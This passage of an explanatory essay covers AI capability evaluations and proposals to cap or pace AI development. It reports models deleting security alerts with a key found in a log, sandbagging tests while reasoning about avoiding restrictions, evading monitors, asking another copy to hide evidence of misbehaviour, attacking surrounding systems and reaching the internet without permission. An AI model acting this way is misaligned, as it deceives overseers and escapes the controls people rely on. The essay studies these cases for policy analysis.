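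Whether cheating should count as a failure depends on what the test is for. A model that steals the answer to a programming problem hasn't shown that it can program, but in a test of hacking, the theft may be the best evidence of ability. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms to finish its attack. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the attack. OpenAI fixed this oversight, the model failed the fixed version, and the company's results list the scenario as a fail. That result is fair for the intended task, but it leaves out what the model could do to a badly run network.

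METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference was reasonable but weaker than an inability argument based on a test the model failed, because a trend would not reveal a sudden jump in ability. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report, and it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

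### Models that hold back

All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2024 that more advanced systems might sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found some sandbagging in GPT-5.3-Codex. The model sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo also found that the model had become much better at sabotage in a simple simulation, and noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability.

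Extra training on human demonstrations should expose many hidden abilities, because it pushes the model directly towards the right answer. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training, and that researchers don't have a good understanding of when the method works.

Another safeguard is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason not to depend on this. When testers pushed Astra to underperform without getting caught, it was able to evade the monitors. The experiment shows that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, not that it would do so unprompted. Even so, when a model like Astra fails a test, testers can't treat reasoning that shows no sign of holding back as proof that it tried.

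A model that recognises a test might also behave better in it than it would elsewhere. This matters most once a developer can no longer claim that the model is unable to cause harm and has to argue that it won't misuse its abilities. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from OpenAI having caught such behaviour, but said it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection.

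The next model, Astra, misbehaved less in a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in. In the test, a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes the difference to better training, which may well be right. But Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so the result is also consistent with METR's worry. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

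The possibility that a model is holding back on tests weakens only claims that it is too weak to be dangerous, and not findings of success, such as the finding that Astra can break into a hardened browser. A wide margin of safety gives some protection against holding back. To fake one, a model would have to fail at easy tasks as well as hard ones, and keep failing at them in ordinary use, where millions of people could notice that it was more capable than its test results suggested.

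## Limits on AI development set by companies and governments

If an AI system is safe only while its optimisation power stays below some level, one response is to forbid anyone to build a stronger one. Optimists predict that AI will stay below the dangerous level, whereas advocates of limits argue that people should keep it there because it may otherwise go higher. People who expect superintelligence can accept the argument for limits, because it doesn't assume that AI will stay below that level without them.

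An advocate of a limit must also show that someone can decide where to set it, measure how close each system is to it and stop developers from exceeding it, and that the added safety is worth the benefits given up. The argument becomes circular again if a government passes a limit and then assures people that AI is safe without evidence that everyone will obey.

### What the proposals would limit

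*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains one of the strictest proposals, an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Since nobody knows where the danger begins, they would set the limit low, and they suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they accept that states might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

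The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in a 2023 open letter. But the signatories set no level of computation or test score at which a system would count as superintelligent, so a regulator would still have to choose a threshold.

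"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, asks the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Signatories included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they did not ask anyone to change speed yet. Their proposal would supply ways to measure and enforce a cap, but leave the cap itself to be set later.

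In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for slower progress straight away. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement among companies in democracies on safety standards and on the rate of unchecked progress, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. He doesn't want training to stop. He says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

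These proposals rest on different estimates of D. Yudkowsky and Soares think that D may be close and that nobody will recognise it in advance, so approaching it more slowly would only postpone the disaster. Amodei thinks developers can raise D by improving their safeguards, and that C may then safely rise as D does.

### Computing power as the thing to cap

Most plans for an enforceable cap start with computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Developers can also estimate the number of operations before training begins. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, though it doesn't forbid them to do so. Eight Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of the early 2020s, would need about a century to do that many operations at 40% of their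 top speed.

Computation is only an input, however, and better algorithms get more out of it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after four years a developer who obeys a cap of 10²⁵ operations can build what would once have taken

10²⁵ × 3⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

By then the eight chips would need about 15 months, instead of a century, to match what 10²⁵ operations could produce when the cap began. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips.

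The figure of three times a year is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was five to fourteen months, which makes a large difference over four years.

| Time for the computation needed to halve | Efficiency gain per year | What a cap of 10²⁵ allows after four years |
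|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

A regulator could lower the cap each year to compensate. With a threefold cut each year, a cap of 10²⁵ would fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years, and inspectors would then have to watch many more, and much smaller, groups of machines. If the regulator assumed the slow rate but the fast one was right, the effective limit would rise about 70-fold in four years despite the yearly cuts.

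There is some evidence that a low cap would lose its effect more slowly. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains depended on scale. Switching to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. For small models, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain over the same eleven years, or about 1.5 times a year. A cap well below the size of today's largest models would therefore deny developers some of the benefit of better algorithms. Both studies cover only past progress, though, when AI systems did little of the research.

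A cap on training also doesn't limit the computation that a finished model uses. Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, without further training. A company held to a fixed training budget would have an incentive to use more computation when running its models, or to run more copies. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit on chips would address this, since the same chips can train and run models, but it would also restrict companies that only want to run existing models for ordinary customers.

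### Capping predictive skill

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable trained AI systems can be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The theorems about proxies don't support that worry, because they concern the harm done by a faulty goal, and a perfectly aligned AI would have the right goal.

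They favour perplexity as the measure, used alongside other tests, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Progress in algorithms wouldn't loosen a cap on perplexity as it loosens a cap on operations, because a better predictor produced with the same computation has a lower perplexity.

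Next-word prediction would be an awkward way of comparing AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at it than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed the human level years ago, when it was much worse than people at most other things. A model can also become far more capable through reinforcement learning or better tools without predicting ordinary text any better. Other tests would be needed to detect such gains. A developer who wanted to stay under the limit could also make a model's predictions slightly worse on purpose.

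Altman and Brockman don't say what the limit should be, but they do say that a developer should show that people can still monitor the model before passing the first threshold. This condition is sensible, though it may be hard for leading models to meet, since Astra has evaded monitors when testers pushed it to.

### Waiting periods

Amodei (2026) had published his own proposals a few hours earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei also wants to bar companies from training or deploying more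 capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards.

A waiting period between generations of models slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose building each generation takes 120 days. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to at most 210 days, so progress continues at a bit more than half its former speed. If automated research cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would hold the cycle at 100 days, ten times as long as without it. However fast automated research became, no company could go through more than about four generations a year. The law would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and older models could go on doing research during the wait.

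Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous capabilities are six generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks, compared with about 18 months for six waits of 90 days.

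Whether 18 months is enough depends on what researchers can learn in that time. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes several critics, including Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, who thinks even the longer waits are too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They think official approval could make matters worse by letting companies carry on as before while appearing safe.

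### How companies' own limits have fared

Companies can limit themselves without a law, but competition gives them reasons not to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers in its title to a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. A penalty that reliably took 2 points from a company that raced would make slowing down the better choice for both.

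In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore removed the promise for close races, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

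Even so, OpenAI has since stopped work several times. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it suspended some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an internal model got round its restrictions and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users had authorised. OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

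The game therefore leaves out that a company may also fear an accident of its own, or the lawsuits and public anger that would follow. But OpenAI's pauses in the summer and September came after a model had misbehaved. Pausing after misbehaviour works as long as people can recover from the first serious failure.

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that this latest delay, by contrast, was not prompted by a security incident. The company has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, while smaller-scale research continues. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial"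 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is modest compared with the pace of the technology. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, even a complete six-week stop would leave that length at about 79% of what it would otherwise have been.

Outsiders can't easily check even that much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that only the company will decide when its safeguards are good enough to go ahead. The commentary accepts that the delay was real, because it had already appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

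Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. If a cap is voluntary, the public therefore has to trust the company's account of what it has limited and for how long.

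### The case against limits

The most direct objection is that delaying AI would let people die who could have been saved. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay held back treatments that would have saved 10 million people. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. At the same rate, a ten-year halt would have to cut it by more than one in 80, and under a permanent ban the deaths would continue indefinitely.

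A similar calculation applies to incomes. If advanced AI were to raise the world's economic growth from 3% a year to 6%, a one-year delay would leave output about 3% lower in every later year. Both calculations depend on guesses about what AI would achieve. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can also reply that the ban would not cover narrower systems, and that some of the medical benefits may not need AI smarter than people, though nobody knows how many.

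Another objection is that a limit binds only those who accept it. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on, China would decide how advanced AI became. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly for this reason, and also because of AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. Thezvi thinks the United States has enough of a lead to be more cautious. Thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country, because if he wouldn't, rivalry isn't his main objection.

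CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an agreement among rivals to limit AI development could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Such an agreement would need inspection. Inspectors can count missiles and find a data centre that draws a billion watts, but they can't see from outside whether the data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

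Limits could also concentrate power. A body that can inspect every large computer and forbid a training run would be very powerful, and so would any military laboratory it exempted. Licences and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, which gives established companies a reason to favour them. Altman and Brockman value competition partly because it helps to prevent such concentration. But an unrestricted race could also concentrate power if the winner gained a lasting advantage. The risk is therefore a reason to be careful about who enforces a cap and who is exempt from it, but only sometimes a reason to reject a cap altogether.

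### The American government's position

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. In September 2026, days after Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, he replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He sees leadership in AI as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismiss the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "stifle" the technology. Reports differ on whether he was rejecting "robust" regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*) or "globalist" regulation (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*). Rejecting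 only "globalist" regulation would leave more room for American rules.

His government does limit computing power abroad. Days before the speech, it moved to require data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get a licence before giving customers access to advanced American chips. The rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from using those chips. So the administration accepts that a state can ration computing power, but objects to doing so at home.

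American law may still change. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders want legislation on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and would pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

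The companies' support for legislation is also in doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicts Anthropic will oppose strong bills in practice, but says it could easily prove him wrong by supporting one.

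Lawmakers may act sooner on export controls. At the end of November they were negotiating whether to add three bills, all supported by Amodei, to a defence law that has to pass before the end of 2026. One bill would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips after their sale abroad, to keep them away from China. Inspectors enforcing an international cap on computation would need much the same records.
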